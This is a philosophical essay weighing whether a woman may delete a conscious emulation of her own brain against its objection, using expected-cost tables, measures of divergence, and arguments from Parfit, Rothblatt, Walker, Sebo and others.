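The judge could make either of two mistakes. One is to let Mara delete a separate person because she took it for herself. The other is to stop her from making a choice that really was her own. Let *p* be the probability that the identity premise is true. To keep things simple, grant Mara the other two premises, so that she is right whenever the emulation is her. Let *D* be the cost of wrongly allowing the deletion and *B* the cost of wrongly blocking it. Then:

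expected cost of allowing = (1 − *p*) × *D*

expected cost of blocking = *p* × *B*

Blocking is better whenever *D*/*B* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose that the judge gives a 10% probability to the view that Mara is one person with two bodies, which seems generous, and 90% to views that don't help her. Parfit's view that the question is empty belongs in the 90%, since it gives her no right to delete anything. (On the teletransporter, 7.5% of philosophers say that there is no fact of the matter, as *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* reports.)

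Wrongly blocking Mara takes away one important decision about her own life and leaves her paying for the computer. Count that as a harm of 1. Wrongly allowing the deletion kills a conscious adult who objected. Suppose this is only 20 times as bad, though most people would probably put the figure far higher. The expected harm is then 0.9 × 20 = 18 for allowing the deletion and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for blocking it.

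All these numbers are invented, so it is worth seeing how far they can change before the answer does:

| Probability that the emulation is Mara | Block if wrongful deletion is worse than wrongful blocking by more than this factor |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 35% | 0.54 |
| 82% | 4.6 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

The 82% in Weaver and Turri's study measures opinion, not the probability that Mara is right. But even a judge who treated it as that probability should stop her if killing a separate person is more than about five times as bad as wrongly overruling her. If it is 20 times as bad, she would have to be more than 95% likely to be right before the judge should let her proceed. Any doubt about self-regard or authority weakens her case further, because she needs all three premises. Some people will refuse to put a killing and a loss of liberty on the same scale. If their reason is that no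 amount of interference could be as bad as a killing, they should block the deletion too.

The harm of wrongful deletion is less certain one minute after the emulation starts. If identity consists mainly of memories, as Hayworth thinks, the loss is tiny, and some people would count it as almost nothing, while others would call it a death. Suppose the judge puts the harm at zero if Hayworth is right and at 20 if those who call it a death are right. With *p* at 10%, blocking is still better unless the judge is more than 99.4% sure that Hayworth is right.

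Pausing the emulation for an hour is harder to judge. If wrongly allowing the pause is about as bad as wrongly forbidding it, Mara needs a probability above 50%. If the pause would spare her serious trouble and hardly bother the emulation, the factor could fall below 0.11, and then the judge should allow it even at 10%. But that decision would depend very little on identity, since we sometimes let people impose a small inconvenience on a stranger for a good enough reason.

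Wilkinson, following Parfit, doubts that choices affecting our future selves are so different from choices affecting others. Someone who takes this point seriously may have to accept rather more paternalism than Mill would have liked. If there is some chance that a smoker's 60-year-old self is a different person, the calculation applied to Mara might also justify the state in taking away his cigarettes today. The case for interfering is weaker for the smoker, though, because his later self isn't there to refuse and he is much more likely than Mara to be harming only himself. On almost every theory in the table, he is his later self, or at least will be.

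The judge can also make blocking less of a burden on Mara. If someone else agrees to run the emulation, she no longer has to pay for it or keep it in her house, and she loses only the power to end it.

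## Measuring how far the original and the emulation have diverged

A judge who has to assess how much is lost by deleting the emulation will find it hardest when the emulation is only a minute old. Many people feel that the original has her strongest claim to control it then, and that she gradually loses that claim as the emulation lives its own life. To test that feeling, we need a way to measure divergence and an account of what is supposed to weaken as divergence grows.

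### Connections from one day to the next

Parfit counts direct psychological connections, which are the nearest thing to a unit of measurement. Someone today might have several thousand of them to someone yesterday, or only one. He doubts that anybody could say exactly how many are enough for strong connectedness, so he sets the threshold at half the normal daily number. If nearly everyone kept at least 4,000 connections from one day to the next (an invented figure), 2,000 would be enough.

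Anomaly (2008) points out in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* that "strong" here refers only to the number of connections, regardless of what they are. A memory of yesterday's lunch therefore counts as much as an intention to leave one's husband.

The threshold can't measure how far the original and the emulation have diverged, because it compares a person only with herself the day before. If the emulation's mind works normally, it will meet the threshold every day for centuries, however little it comes to resemble the original. But direct connections become fewer over longer periods, which is how Reid's old general came to forget stealing the apples.

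In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Parfit assumes that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, it is more plausible to say that it matters less, and in extreme cases that it doesn't matter at all. Most of us already think this way about relatives. We may have a special duty to help a sister, a weaker one to help a cousin, and none to help someone very distantly related. Parfit suggests that a convict whose connections to his criminal past are weak may deserve less punishment, much as an accomplice deserves less if he had a smaller part in the crime. He says that his view of identity supports such claims, not that it entails them.

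Parfit had used this assumption to argue that we can rationally care less about our distant future, but by 1984 he had accepted Shelly Kagan's objection that this begs the question. If someone says that connectedness is an exception to a general rule, we can't refute them by repeating the rule. Parfit compares this to drawing a black marble from a jar and insisting that it must be white because every marble in the jar is white. He still thinks that if I face a day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years, it can't be irrational for me to care less about the later one. As Anomaly stresses, this allows concern to follow connectedness but doesn't require it.

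Parfit's view that we can wrong our later selves is probably the best support for the idea that the original's authority fades. But his view concerns a person's authority over her own later life, and the original is deciding about the emulation's life.

### Counting Mara's days

A cruder measure is to count days. At 40 Mara has lived about 14,600 of them, and both of her successors have all of these in their past. If the emulation has lived *d* days since the scan, then:

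shared fraction = 14,600 / (14,600 + *d*)

An emulation needn't run at human speed, so *d* can be much larger than the number of days on the calendar.

| Time since the scan | Speed of the emulation | Days it has lived since | Share of its days in common with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Human | 30 | 99.8% |
| One year | Human | 365 | 97.6% |
| One minute | 1,000 times human | 0.7 | 99.995% |
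| 30 days | 1,000 times human | 30,000 | 33% |

In the last row the emulation has lived about 82 years on its own, twice as long as the life it shares with the original. For the original only a month has gone by, and 99.8% of her days are still shared. How far the two have diverged therefore depends heavily on whose days we count. If Mara embezzled money in February, the emulation could plead on 31 March that the crime was 82 years ago and that it remembers almost nothing about it, while the original could hardly say the same. If the judge takes a week to think about the case, the emulation will live another 19 years in that time.

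### Why the count misleads

Counting days gives every day the same weight, but people remember far more of yesterday than of a day twenty years ago. If a day's weight instead halves every year, the shared forty years make up only about 50% of the emulation's past after a year apart, not 97.6%. If the weight halves every five years, they make up about 87%. After 82 subjective years, they make up practically nothing at either rate.

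Nobody knows the right rate, and a single rate is probably wrong. Some childhood days may leave few memories but shape a person's character more than last week did. Other early days taught Mara only what nearly everyone learns, such as how to speak or swim. Parfit also counts these skills as direct connections, but not as *distinctive* ones, because they don't set her apart from other people.

Even with the right weights, we could not tell from a measure of divergence what either of them wants. Suppose Mara went into the scanner planning to sell her late mother's house. In its first hour, the emulation reads an old letter that the original has never opened, asking her to keep the house. The emulation now wants to keep it, and the original still wants to sell. Mara had lived about 350,000 hours before the scan, so the two share over 99.999% of their hours but disagree completely about the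 house. The disagreement over deletion can start even sooner, because the emulation only has to learn that it is the one in the computer.

An emulation that spends a year alone in a quiet virtual room might come out with the same plans and opinions it had before. A judge who wants to know whether the original and the emulation still agree about something should therefore ask both of them.

### Fading authority and growing loss

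People who think time matters often say both that the original's authority over the emulation fades and that deleting the emulation destroys more as the months pass. These claims are easy to confuse, but the first is about who may decide, while the second is about how much is lost regardless of who decides.

An emulation can have diverged far from the original even when deleting it would destroy little. Suppose the emulation has run for a year, and a second ago the clinic made a copy of it that will start as soon as the original presses delete. The deletion would destroy only about a second of memories, but if a year of separate life has weakened the original's authority over the emulation, the copy does not restore it.

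Suppose a clinic pauses the emulation after its first minute and leaves it paused for ten years. The emulation has no new experiences in that time, but the original forgets a good deal, so some of the memories they once shared now exist only in the emulation. Deleting it would destroy more than it would have ten years earlier.

A bigger loss doesn't by itself reduce a person's authority to decide. A woman of 60 has more memories to lose than she had at 20, but she is just as entitled to refuse an operation that would save her life. Nor does a loss being small give anyone else authority over it. A stranger has no right to erase your last minute of memory just because it was only a minute.

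### Whether there is anything to fade

The original's authority can fade only if she had it to begin with. On most theories of identity, the emulation was never the same person as the original, so identity gave her no authority on 1 March that she could lose by 1 April. On Cerullo's branching view, they share an identity for an instant at most, so any authority it gave her would end abruptly rather than gradually.

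Psychological connectedness declines between a person and her successors. Parfit imagines people who reproduce by dividing, as amoebae do. Every descendant of the first, Eve, is psychologically continuous with her, but their direct connections to her weaken with each generation. Descendants on separate branches aren't continuous with each other. Similarly, the emulation and the original both gradually lose their connections to the woman as she was before the scan, at the same rate if the emulation runs at human speed. If that woman had authority over her later selves, perhaps it weakens as those connections do. The original can't claim that authority as hers alone, because her own connections to the woman are weakening too.

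The resemblance between the two also declines. In a passage Parfit quotes, Bernard Williams imagines many copies of one woman, Mary Smith, who become "increasingly blurred or written over" as copies but more and more individual in their own right. Resemblance doesn't give one person authority over another, even between identical twins. It does help the original guess the emulation's wishes, which would matter if a fault left the emulation unable to communicate, but not while it is saying no.

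The fading claim is more plausible if we give up strict identity. Karnofsky, in *What counts as death?*, says that in an important sense he stops existing at every moment and a new person replaces him. He cares about his future selves roughly as he cares about friends, because they share so much with him and will carry on his projects and relationships. On his view, if someone made several copies of him, he would be all of them in one sense and none of them in another. Someone who agrees could argue that the original's authority over herself tomorrow was never based on identity, so she might have the same sort of authority over a very similar emulation, and less of it as they diverge.

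This is the most promising version, but it overlooks Aaronson's distinction, in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, between a person's later stages and her copies. The stages are connected by "a single, linear chain of causation", and you can't meet one and talk to it. When the original decides something for herself tomorrow, she has nobody else to ask, whereas she can ask the emulation whenever she likes. Karnofsky's reasons for caring about his future selves are also mostly reasons to want them to continue.

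So the claim that the original's authority fades concedes too much, even though people usually make it to protect the emulation. Accepting it means accepting that she had that authority on the first day, and the argument is then about when it ended.

### A copy a few seconds old

The claim about loss is more plausible, and it gives the original a reason to delete the emulation quickly. If she does so within seconds, she can say that almost nothing has been lost, because a nearly identical mind continues in her own head.

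The answer depends partly on how much experience there is when two brains are in the same state. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses *Duplication* for the view that there are two experiences, and *Unification* for the view that there is one experience with two physical bases. He sets personal identity aside, since one person might have two experiences at once.

Bostrom supports Duplication with a case about pain. Suppose somebody is about to copy a brain that is in agony. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so there is no objection to making it on grounds of suffering. Bostrom finds that very hard to believe. He also thinks the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably already occurs somewhere. Unification would then imply that we could never cause any pain. Your own brain might produce experience only from 10:32 to 10:34 tonight,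 while it was in a state that occurs nowhere else.

He also argues that Unification would undermine science. In a universe that contains every possible observation, some observers will misread the temperature of the background radiation left over from the Big Bang. We can trust our reading because far more observers get it right than wrong. But if identical experiences count only once, the right readings are no more common than the wrong ones.

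These are good reasons to accept Duplication, though someone already sure of Unification could look for other ways around them. Mara's case hardly depends on Duplication, because her brain and the emulation were never in the same state for more than an instant. One was looking at a clinic and the other at a virtual room, so even on Unification there are two streams of experience almost from the start. But Duplication doesn't establish how bad it is to stop one of them, since Bostrom's argument is about adding pain and a painless deletion adds none.

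Kent asks a question that bears more directly on the value of a life. In his example, Alice is 21 and dying of a disease that has spared her brain. We could scan it and run the rest of her life on a computer, repeating exactly the same life many times. Each run is isolated from the world and from the other runs. Would a thousand runs be worth a thousand times as much as one? One intuition, which he calls *replication futility*, is that the extra runs add nothing. A weaker one, *replication inferiority*, is that they add less than the lives of different people would. Kent finds the weaker one hard to avoid. He would be happy if someone promised him an extra year of life as an emulation, but he would feel little more gratitude on hearing that the same year would also run on several other computers.

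Exact repetition isn't essential to this. If a few pixels of Alice's vision flickered in one of the runs, that run would surely not become much more valuable. Kent therefore looks for a distance *d* between two lives *L* and *L′* such that lives close together have nearly the same value *V*:

if *d*(*L*, *L′*) < ε, then |*V*(*L*) − *V*(*L′*)| < δ(ε)

Here δ(ε) shrinks to zero as ε does. He would also need a rule for the value of several lives taken together, because he wants to know how much value a near-copy adds. He recognizes the danger that such a rule might imply that some groups of living people are worth less than others because their members are too much alike.

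The original could use replication futility to argue that a few seconds of near-identical experience add almost nothing to the world, and she may be right about those seconds. But Alice's runs are the same from beginning to end, while Mara's successors share only their past. If the emulation keeps running, it may have decades of life that are nothing like the original's, and deleting it early prevents them. Kent is also asking which lives to create. Creating a second Alice can be pointless even if switching her off would harm her once she exists and is asking you not to.

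The original's better argument is a comparison with amnesia. Someone who takes Parfit's sleeping pill forgets the half-hour before she falls asleep, and nobody calls that a death. If the emulation ends after ten seconds, the original survives with all its other memories, so she can argue that this is just like losing ten seconds.

Parfit would probably see some force in this. He thinks that if a man dies within minutes of his replica starting, the overlap makes little difference to what he can hope for. But if they have lived apart for forty years, Parfit thinks the man's relation to his replica is still better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as ordinary survival. So the longer the two have lived apart, the less comfort the one who is about to end, in Mara's case the emulation, can take in the other.

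But Parfit took the pill willingly. If someone slips the same drug into your drink after you have refused it, they have wronged you, even though you lose only half an hour. So the comparison may show that deleting a ten-second-old emulation is much less bad than an ordinary killing, but it doesn't show that the original may do it over the emulation's objection.

Some copies might not object to being ended. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), imagines an economy in which emulations routinely copy themselves for a few hours' work and then end the copies. He expects many emulations to think of this as forgetting an afternoon, because another copy goes on with nearly the same memories. Those who took this attitude would get more work and make more copies, so the attitude would spread.

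That gives us reason to predict the attitude, but not to share it. Parfit notes that evolution would have given us special concern for our own future whether or not such concern was justified, so the fact that we all have it is no evidence that it is. Likewise, if a relaxed view of deletion spreads because it is profitable, its spread is no evidence that the view is justified. Mara's emulation also differs from Hanson's workers in that it does not agree to be deleted.

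### Backups and the length of the gap

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) argues that how wrong it is to delete an emulation depends on what is lost. He opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, "except possibly by their owner", and considers the destruction worse the more valuable the thing is, the longer it took to create and the harder it is to replace. Deleting the last copy of an emulated brain should therefore count as murder. If other copies exist, someone can restore the deleted one, so deleting it is "at worst like property damage".

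Mara has no backup of her emulation, but for the first few seconds it is nearly identical to her. On Aaronson's principle, deleting it then destroys very little, but deleting it after 30 days at 1,000 times human speed destroys 82 years of experience that exist nowhere else. His exception for owners doesn't settle the dispute, because Mara may own the computer, but the thoughts in it belong to the emulation unless she has already shown that the emulation is her.

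Aaronson counts it as an advantage that his rule doesn't depend on anybody's experience, since he doubts that we could ever find out whether an emulation is conscious. But we are assuming that Mara's is, and in that case the rule leaves out an important fact, which is whether anyone will ever run the backup. Suppose the original makes a perfect backup, deletes the running emulation, and puts the file in a drawer for good. Somebody could restore it, so by Aaronson's rule she has only damaged property, even though a backup that nobody will run makes no difference to the emulation.

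Even a backup that someone does run may be out of date. In Schwitzgebel's *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (March 2026), Shriya is a conscious 35-year-old AI person who pays for a yearly backup. She is destroyed in a parachuting accident in August, and a week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from the March backup. She has lost five months and will have to retake her knitting course. Schwitzgebel suggests that this may be more like amnesia than death. Restoring her from a ten-year-old backup would lose much more, and restoring her from one made when she was five would be much more like death, since the child would probably grow up to be a very different person.

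Suppose Mara's clinic had kept the scan from 1 March and restarted it straight after a deletion. The losses would compare with Shriya's like this:

| Case | Time lost | Share of the life lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mara's emulation after 30 days | 30 days | 0.2% |
| Shriya, backup from March | 5 months | 1.2% |
| Mara's emulation after a year | 1 year | 2.4% |
| Shriya, backup from age 25 | 10 years | 29% |
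| Mara's emulation after 30 days at 1,000 times human speed | 82 years | 67% |
| Shriya, backup from age five | 30 years | 86% |

The percentages are still a count of days, so they have the same faults as before. Losing 82 years would at least leave a grown woman who knows what she cares about, whereas the five-year-old Shriya isn't yet much like the woman who jumped. Schwitzgebel's other examples also depend on the length of the gap. If the old Shriya promised in July to give lectures in China, perhaps the new one should give them if the gap is five months, but perhaps not if it is five years.

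One of the examples casts doubt on whether backups save anyone. Suppose the old Shriya committed a crime in July. The new one could argue that if a duplicate had started running in March, right after the backup, and lived its own life from then on, nobody would blame it for what the other Shriya did in July. She could add that her case differs only in that the backup started running later. Schwitzgebel offers this as a defence against punishment, but it also applies to deletion. If a duplicate that is already running is somebody else, and a delay makes no difference, then the restored Shriya is also somebody else, and the Shriya who jumped is dead.

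A defender of backups could reply that the delay does matter, because without it two Shriyas exist at once and only one can be the old one. This reply relies on the non-branching clause again, which makes a person's survival depend on when a technician presses a button. Or the defender could say that a running duplicate is as good as a backup, in which case the emulation survives its own deletion as long as the original is alive. The emulation would then have to believe it is about to wake up in the original's kitchen with no memory of the virtual room. A judge could still order the clinic to make a backup during the case as a precaution against accidents, but it would be a mistake to treat the backup as a reason to let the original go ahead.

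## Deciding who speaks if both are one person

Suppose the judge grants, despite these doubts, that the emulation is Mara, however long it has run. The original then says that Mara has the last word about Mara. But the original wants the emulation gone, and the emulation wants to go on living. Knowing that both are one person doesn't settle which wish is Mara's decision.

### One person on two substrates

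Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer who founded a satellite-radio business and a biotechnology company, has given the fullest defense of the view that a person and their digital copy share one identity. She calls the copy a *mindclone*, which *Mindclone Technoselves* defines as a software mind that experts judge close enough to a brain-based original to share a single identity with it. Shared identity is part of the definition, so an emulation that experts judged to be somebody else wouldn't be a mindclone.

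A mindclone is made from a large store of someone's messages, videos and other records, not from a brain scan. Software processes these records until it reproduces the person's memories, manner and values. The result might be only a simulation, but Rothblatt's argument about identity applies at least as well to an emulation copied from Mara's brain.

In *What Are Mindclones?*, Rothblatt argues that a person is a pattern of thinking, not a body. In her view, a mindclone lets you be in two places at once, as a telephone does for your voice. She expects most people and their mindclones to keep their memories synchronised, but she thinks even those who go separate ways will still be one person after years apart. A friend you visit after ten years in Ethiopia, and again after another ten in China, finds you changed each time but still recognises you.

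One reader objected in the comments that you wouldn't see through four eyes if your copy stood beside you. Another pointed out that the original would feel pain its copy didn't, and someone replied that you don't feel last year's pain today either, though it was yours. That is a fair answer to the claim that one person must feel everything at once. But the traveller who comes home from China remembers Ethiopia and can speak for both decades. If the original and the emulation don't synchronise, neither can speak for the year the other has lived.

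For Rothblatt, a mindclone must share the original's most important memories and a similar pattern of forgetting, so that the original can say that the mindclone is her and she is the mindclone. It doesn't have to be an exact copy, since no mind matches even itself from day to day. *How can a mindclone be an exact copy of a person's mind?* (2011) points out that people forget more than half of what they take in within an hour. Mara's emulation would easily meet Rothblatt's standard on its first day.

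### A year of proof before anyone may delete

The law would want more than the original's word. Rothblatt's *What if the Mindware Is Buggy* (2010) proposes three conditions that a mindclone must meet before a government agency gives it the original's legal identity:

- The original swears that for at least a year the mindclone has shown the same personality, memories, beliefs and values as she has. She also accepts that any reward or penalty for the mindclone is hers too.
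- The records and software behind the mindclone meet official standards.
- The agency may also want one or more psychologists to certify the shared identity, after meeting both of them for perhaps an hour a week over at least a year.

Rothblatt compares the waiting period with the year of therapy that agencies generally required before changing the sex on someone's identity documents, and with the years an immigrant must wait for citizenship.

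Until then, the mindclone has the legal standing of its creator's child, and neglecting or killing it is a crime. After certification, the original may do with the mindclone whatever she may do with herself. If it develops a serious fault and diverges from her, she may have it repaired or end it painlessly. Rothblatt writes that this "would not be murder", because the mindclone is part of the original's identity.

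Combined with the separation procedure that Rothblatt proposed two years later, the rules would apply to Mara like this:

| Stage | Legal standing of the emulation | May the original delete it? |
|---|---|---|
| First year | Its creator's child | No |
| After certification | One person with the original | Yes, if it is painless, and the emulation has the same power over her |
| After a legal separation | A person in its own right | No |

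So the fullest defence of shared identity rules out the deletion both after one minute and after one month. Under Rothblatt's scheme, the original has no claim over the emulation until at least a year has passed, though many people feel that her claim is strongest in the first minutes. Even after that year, she would have to swear that the emulation shares her values while the emulation is asking a court for protection from her.

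Rothblatt finds it ironic that you may end a perfect copy of yourself, while ending a poorer one is murder. She answers that we already treat suicide and infanticide very differently, and that people may wreck their own careers but not somebody else's. Her answer repeats the self-regard premise, and it depends on the certificate changing whose life is at stake.

But her reason for protecting uncertified copies is that she thinks no society will go on treating them as property once people have watched them beg for their lives. A certified mindclone can beg in exactly the same words. If begging is a reason to protect an uncertified copy, it is hard to see why a certificate should cancel that reason.

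Rothblatt's book *Virtually Human* (2014) may take a harder line. The Escapist's review of it, *Would You Clone Your Mind to Live Forever?*, reports that she wants deleting a mindclone to carry the same penalties as abusing a mind in a living brain. She may have changed her mind since 2010. Or she may mean the rule only for people other than the original, since the law usually treats people who harm themselves differently from people who harm others. The 2010 post is therefore the clearest support for the original in Rothblatt's work, but it may not be her last view.

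In Regalado's *Q&A with Futurist Martine Rothblatt* (2014), Rothblatt said she feared the creation of a class of conscious digital slaves, and she never meant to protect owners.

### When Mara is of two minds

Rothblatt (2012) argues in *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person* that a quarrel doesn't prove there are two people. One person is often "of two minds" about a decision, and nobody concludes that they are two people. She is writing about versions of a person revived after death or preservation, but the reasoning applies just as well to Mara.

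It is a good reply to the claim that disagreement alone makes two people, but it gives much less support to the original's control. When Mara hesitated over her mother's house before the scan, she felt the pull of both options, and she would live with what she had given up whichever she chose. Nobody now feels both sides of the dispute about deletion. The original doesn't feel the emulation's wish to live, and if she gets her way, she won't feel the loss either.

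The comparison may even count against Mara. Suppose a patient agrees to an amputation at nine o'clock and refuses it at a quarter past. A careful surgeon waits rather than picking the answer she prefers, because the patient hasn't decided. The authority premise gives the last word to a competent adult's decision, and if Mara really is of two minds about the deletion, she hasn't made one either.

The original could reply that people often act while torn, and that we don't stop someone from resigning because she has misgivings. That's true, but someone who resigns despite misgivings has weighed and overruled them herself. The original hasn't weighed the emulation's refusal in this way, and has at most heard it as one hears another person's objection.

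Rothblatt also lets either version leave. A version that wants a separate legal identity would go to court with psychologists who certify that it has become different enough to count as a new person, and would receive the equivalent of a birth certificate. One version could also start the process against another that was self-destructive. She models this on "no fault" divorce, in which neither spouse has to prove that the other did anything wrong. In 2012 she thought the vast majority of versions would choose to stay together. Two years later, as Hiscott reports in *Martine Rothblatt explains the future of mindclones*, she thought mindclones might "divorce" their originals up to half the time.

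The right to leave would be useless if the original could delete the emulation while its application was pending. Rothblatt doesn't discuss that situation, but a court that wanted her separation procedure to work would have to suspend the power to delete as soon as the emulation applied, so the original would keep control only as long as the emulation accepted it.

A very young emulation might fail the test, since psychologists could hardly say that it had become a different person in a week, but it has a child's protection during its first year. The risk is greatest for an emulation that obtained its certificate, stayed very like the original and then disagreed with the original about this one question. In that case, Rothblatt's 2010 rule and her 2012 procedure conflict, and she doesn't say which should take precedence.

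### The emulation's equal claim

Rothblatt gives the mindclone the same power over the original that the original has over the mindclone. Strict identity seems to require this, since identity is symmetric. The emulation may also decide whether to end its own life, and it has decided not to.

Any original who relies on the identity argument should worry about her emulation's power over her. If the emulation took control of her implanted insulin pump, it could kill her painlessly and say it had acted only on itself.

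Mara's one reply is that a person can hold a power in one capacity and lack it in another. The same woman may sign a company's cheques as its treasurer but not as one of its shareholders. Similarly, it would be consistent to say that Mara may delete the emulation when she acts through her biological body, but may not harm that body when she acts through the computer. But the treasurer's power comes from her office, not from who she is, and Mara's would come from something about the biological body. She would need a separate reason to think that the body gives her this power.

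Without one, the judge needs a rule that treats both of them alike. There are at least four:

- *Whoever acts first decides.* The original wins because she has the password. If they exchanged passwords, the emulation would win.
- *Both must agree.* The emulation refuses, so it keeps running.
- *Each decides whether her own stream of experience continues.* The emulation keeps running, and the original is safe from it.
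- *A coin decides.* The original has an even chance of getting her way.

Letting whoever acts first decide is the only rule that guarantees the original gets what she wants, but it rewards speed and access, which have nothing to do with who anyone is. Requiring both to agree would work badly for small matters, since either could block the other out of spite, though it is less troubling for a deletion that nobody can undo. Tossing a coin is fair when two people need one thing and can't share it, such as the last place in a lifeboat, but here the original can live perfectly well while the emulation runs.

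That leaves the third rule, which always gives an answer and never lets the original or the emulation end the other. It also fits the reasons behind Mill's harm principle, because whoever decides also bears the result. The original can't object that the rule ignores her identity with the emulation, since it gives Mara control of every part of Mara's life. It only requires that decisions about each part be made by whichever of the two is living it.

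### Age, body and legal papers

The original may answer that she has the stronger claim because she is 40 and the emulation began only on 1 March. But if they are one person, they share Mara's date of birth. Only a new stream of experience began in March, so she is claiming seniority for the older stream. We don't ordinarily think that the elder of two twins may decide whether the younger lives. Seniority could also favor the emulation, because after 30 days at 1,000 times human speed, its new stream alone is about twice as long as her whole life.

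She may say instead that she has Mara's body. An animalist would consider that decisive, but would also deny that the emulation is Mara. If both are Mara, as we have granted, the body belongs to the emulation as much as to her. She could still argue that a living body deserves some priority over a computer, perhaps because nobody can back it up. That might justify saving her first in a fire, but it wouldn't justify deleting the emulation when neither is in danger.

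If both of them are Mara, her legal papers can't settle which one decides, because her passport, the deeds to the house and the receipt for the computer are all in the name they share. A government could settle the matter by accepting only signatures in ink from a living hand, and that might be a sensible rule for selling a house. Banks make similar rules for joint accounts so that they know whose instructions to follow, but nobody thinks such a rule gives one account holder power over the other's life.

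Competence is the best of these tie-breakers, because it affects how well someone can decide. But both are competent in the case we started with, so it favours neither. If dementia later impaired the original, competence would favour the emulation, without the reversal of identity that occurs under Nozick's rule. According to The Escapist, Rothblatt's book raises the question of whether a mindclone should be able to overrule an original with Alzheimer's disease, but doesn't pursue it.

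Each tie-breaker may deserve some weight in some disputes, but the original offered the identity argument as a way to avoid such disputes. If she now claims the right to decide because she is older, made of flesh, or the registered owner, she has to defend that claim as she would if the emulation were a stranger.

### Deleting another token of the same type

Token identity does distinguish the two. On the account of uploading that Walker defends, whether someone is the same token depends on the body, and whether someone is the same type depends on psychology. He applies this to Parfit's branch-line traveller. The man on Earth is the same token and the same type as the man who entered the scanner, but the replica on Mars is only the same type, so the man on Earth has more claim to be Parfit.

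This gives the original a tie-breaker based on identity, since she is Mara in both senses and the emulation is Mara in only one. But to use it, she must admit that she and the emulation are different tokens. She then has to show that doing something to another token of her type is doing it to herself.

It is hard to find anyone in this story who is both Mara and harmed by the deletion in the way the argument needs. The type loses nothing, and neither does the token in the kitchen. The token in the virtual room loses its life, but it isn't the one who decides. Walker's own language supports this reading. He says that when a traveller's body is destroyed and a replica carries on, the type survives but the original token is dead, and that we may reasonably regret that death.

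Walker's examples do show that people sometimes care more about the type. In one, aliens offer you an unknown Shakespeare play, either in Shakespeare's own hand with the last two pages missing or in a complete copy by an assistant. Most of us would take the complete copy. In another, you will have a stroke tonight that will ruin your memory and intelligence. The aliens can make a healthy replica of you, but only one of you may survive. Walker reports that most people he has asked would rather the replica survived.

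Even if they are right, they are choosing for themselves. The person who will have the stroke gives up her own token so that her type will do better. If the replica were already awake and she had it destroyed so that she could live, nobody would call that a sacrifice. Mara's choice is of this second kind, except that she isn't ill and her life doesn't depend on it.

Walker also says he would mind the theft of the *Hamlet* he has had since his student days more than the theft of one he bought yesterday. The original might conclude from this that a minute-old emulation is no great loss. But a book is valuable to its owner, and the question here is how much the emulation's life is worth to the emulation.

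Another argument in Walker's paper works against the original, although she could try to borrow it. Walker thinks that if metaphysics doesn't settle identity, we may choose a public rule by its consequences. In his example, McCoy and Hatfield want to kill each other, and McCoy believes that he would survive as a replica. If the law ties identity to the body, McCoy can murder Hatfield and step into a replicating machine. His replica then goes free, because legally it was born after the crime. Walker concludes that the law should tie identity to psychology instead. He develops the point about punishment in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* (2020).

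The same test applies to deletion. Under a rule that lets people destroy other tokens of their own type, anyone could legally make copies for unpleasant work and delete the ones that complained. An emulation could legally kill its original and go on living in her house. A rule with those results is at least as bad as the one that frees McCoy. The law can consistently forbid tokens to kill each other while holding each one answerable for what its type did before the copying. Mara's successors would then all have her debts and criminal record.

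### Fair terms between a day self and a night self

The original may feel that this treats an inner conflict too much like a conflict between two people, since people restrain themselves all the time. Sebo's *The Just Soul* begins with someone on a road trip who wants to start early tomorrow and knows she will want to drink tonight. Most of us think she may pour away the beer and lock herself in her room, but may not do the same to her friend Doug, even though his drinking would delay the trip just as much.

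Sebo doubts that the difference is as deep as it seems, and tests this by turning you and Doug into one person in four steps. You are a poet who goes to bed early, while Doug plays punk rock and starts his day with a six-pack.

1. A scientist scans both of your brains, destroys your bodies and builds one new body. From six in the morning it has your mind, and from six in the evening it has Doug's. Neither of you remembers the other's hours.
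2. The scientist then gives you a shared memory, so that each of you wakes up remembering what the other did.
3. Next, you come to share most of your beliefs, desires and aims, though not all of them.
4. Finally, you both start using "I" for the whole human being, and you call each other "my day self" and "my night self".

After every step, Sebo asks whether one of you may get your way by wrecking the other's possessions, drugging the shared body or making threats. Intuitively, the answer is no each time. Sharing a body gives you more to fight about, and sharing memories and aims makes it easier to compromise, but neither makes it acceptable to coerce the other. By the end, the two of you have every kind of continuity that the standard theories of personal identity require, so on those theories you are one person. Sebo thinks you still owe each other justice.

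Sebo's explanation comes from Hume and John Rawls, who described the conditions that make justice possible and necessary. The conditions are that the members of a group want different things from life, live in the same place, depend on the same scarce resources, have roughly equal powers, are each partly selfish and partly kind, and can be hurt. Where these conditions hold between two selves, they have to agree on fair rules and may force each other only as far as enforcing those rules requires.

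Mara's two successors meet most of the conditions. They want different things, and they share a name, a bank account and a sister. But unlike a day self and a night self, they don't share a body, and this weakens the original's case. Sebo allows selves in one body to interfere with each other far more than friends may. If a fair arrangement needs Doug, the night self, in bed by two, the day self may in an extreme case put a sleeping pill in his food, because otherwise his night will ruin the day self's morning. The emulation can't affect the original's body in this way, so she has much less need to protect herself from it and much less excuse for using force.

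It is doubtful that the two meet the condition of roughly equal power, since the original can switch the emulation off and the emulation may be able to do nothing to her. If justice requires rough equality, perhaps they owe each other none. But Sebo argues only that meeting these conditions is *enough* to make two selves separate objects of moral concern. Something else might also be enough, such as being conscious and having a will of one's own. It would be very strange if the original could end her duties to the emulation by changing a password so that it could no longer affect her.

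The original can make a deeper objection. Sebo assumes, with Parfit, that personal identity isn't what matters in morality, and the original denies this. On her view, Doug stops having claims against you as soon as the two of you become one person. The argument can't refute that view, but she then has to say when this happens, and none of the steps looks right. You aren't entitled to poison Doug's evenings because you remember them, have come to like his music, or call him "I".

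Someone could still argue that by the fourth step a person is only restraining themselves, and that pouring away the beer needs no justification. I think many readers would agree in the case of beer.

The night self returns the next evening and can complain, bargain or buy more, but the emulation can do none of this once the original deletes it.

### Two hemispheres in one patient

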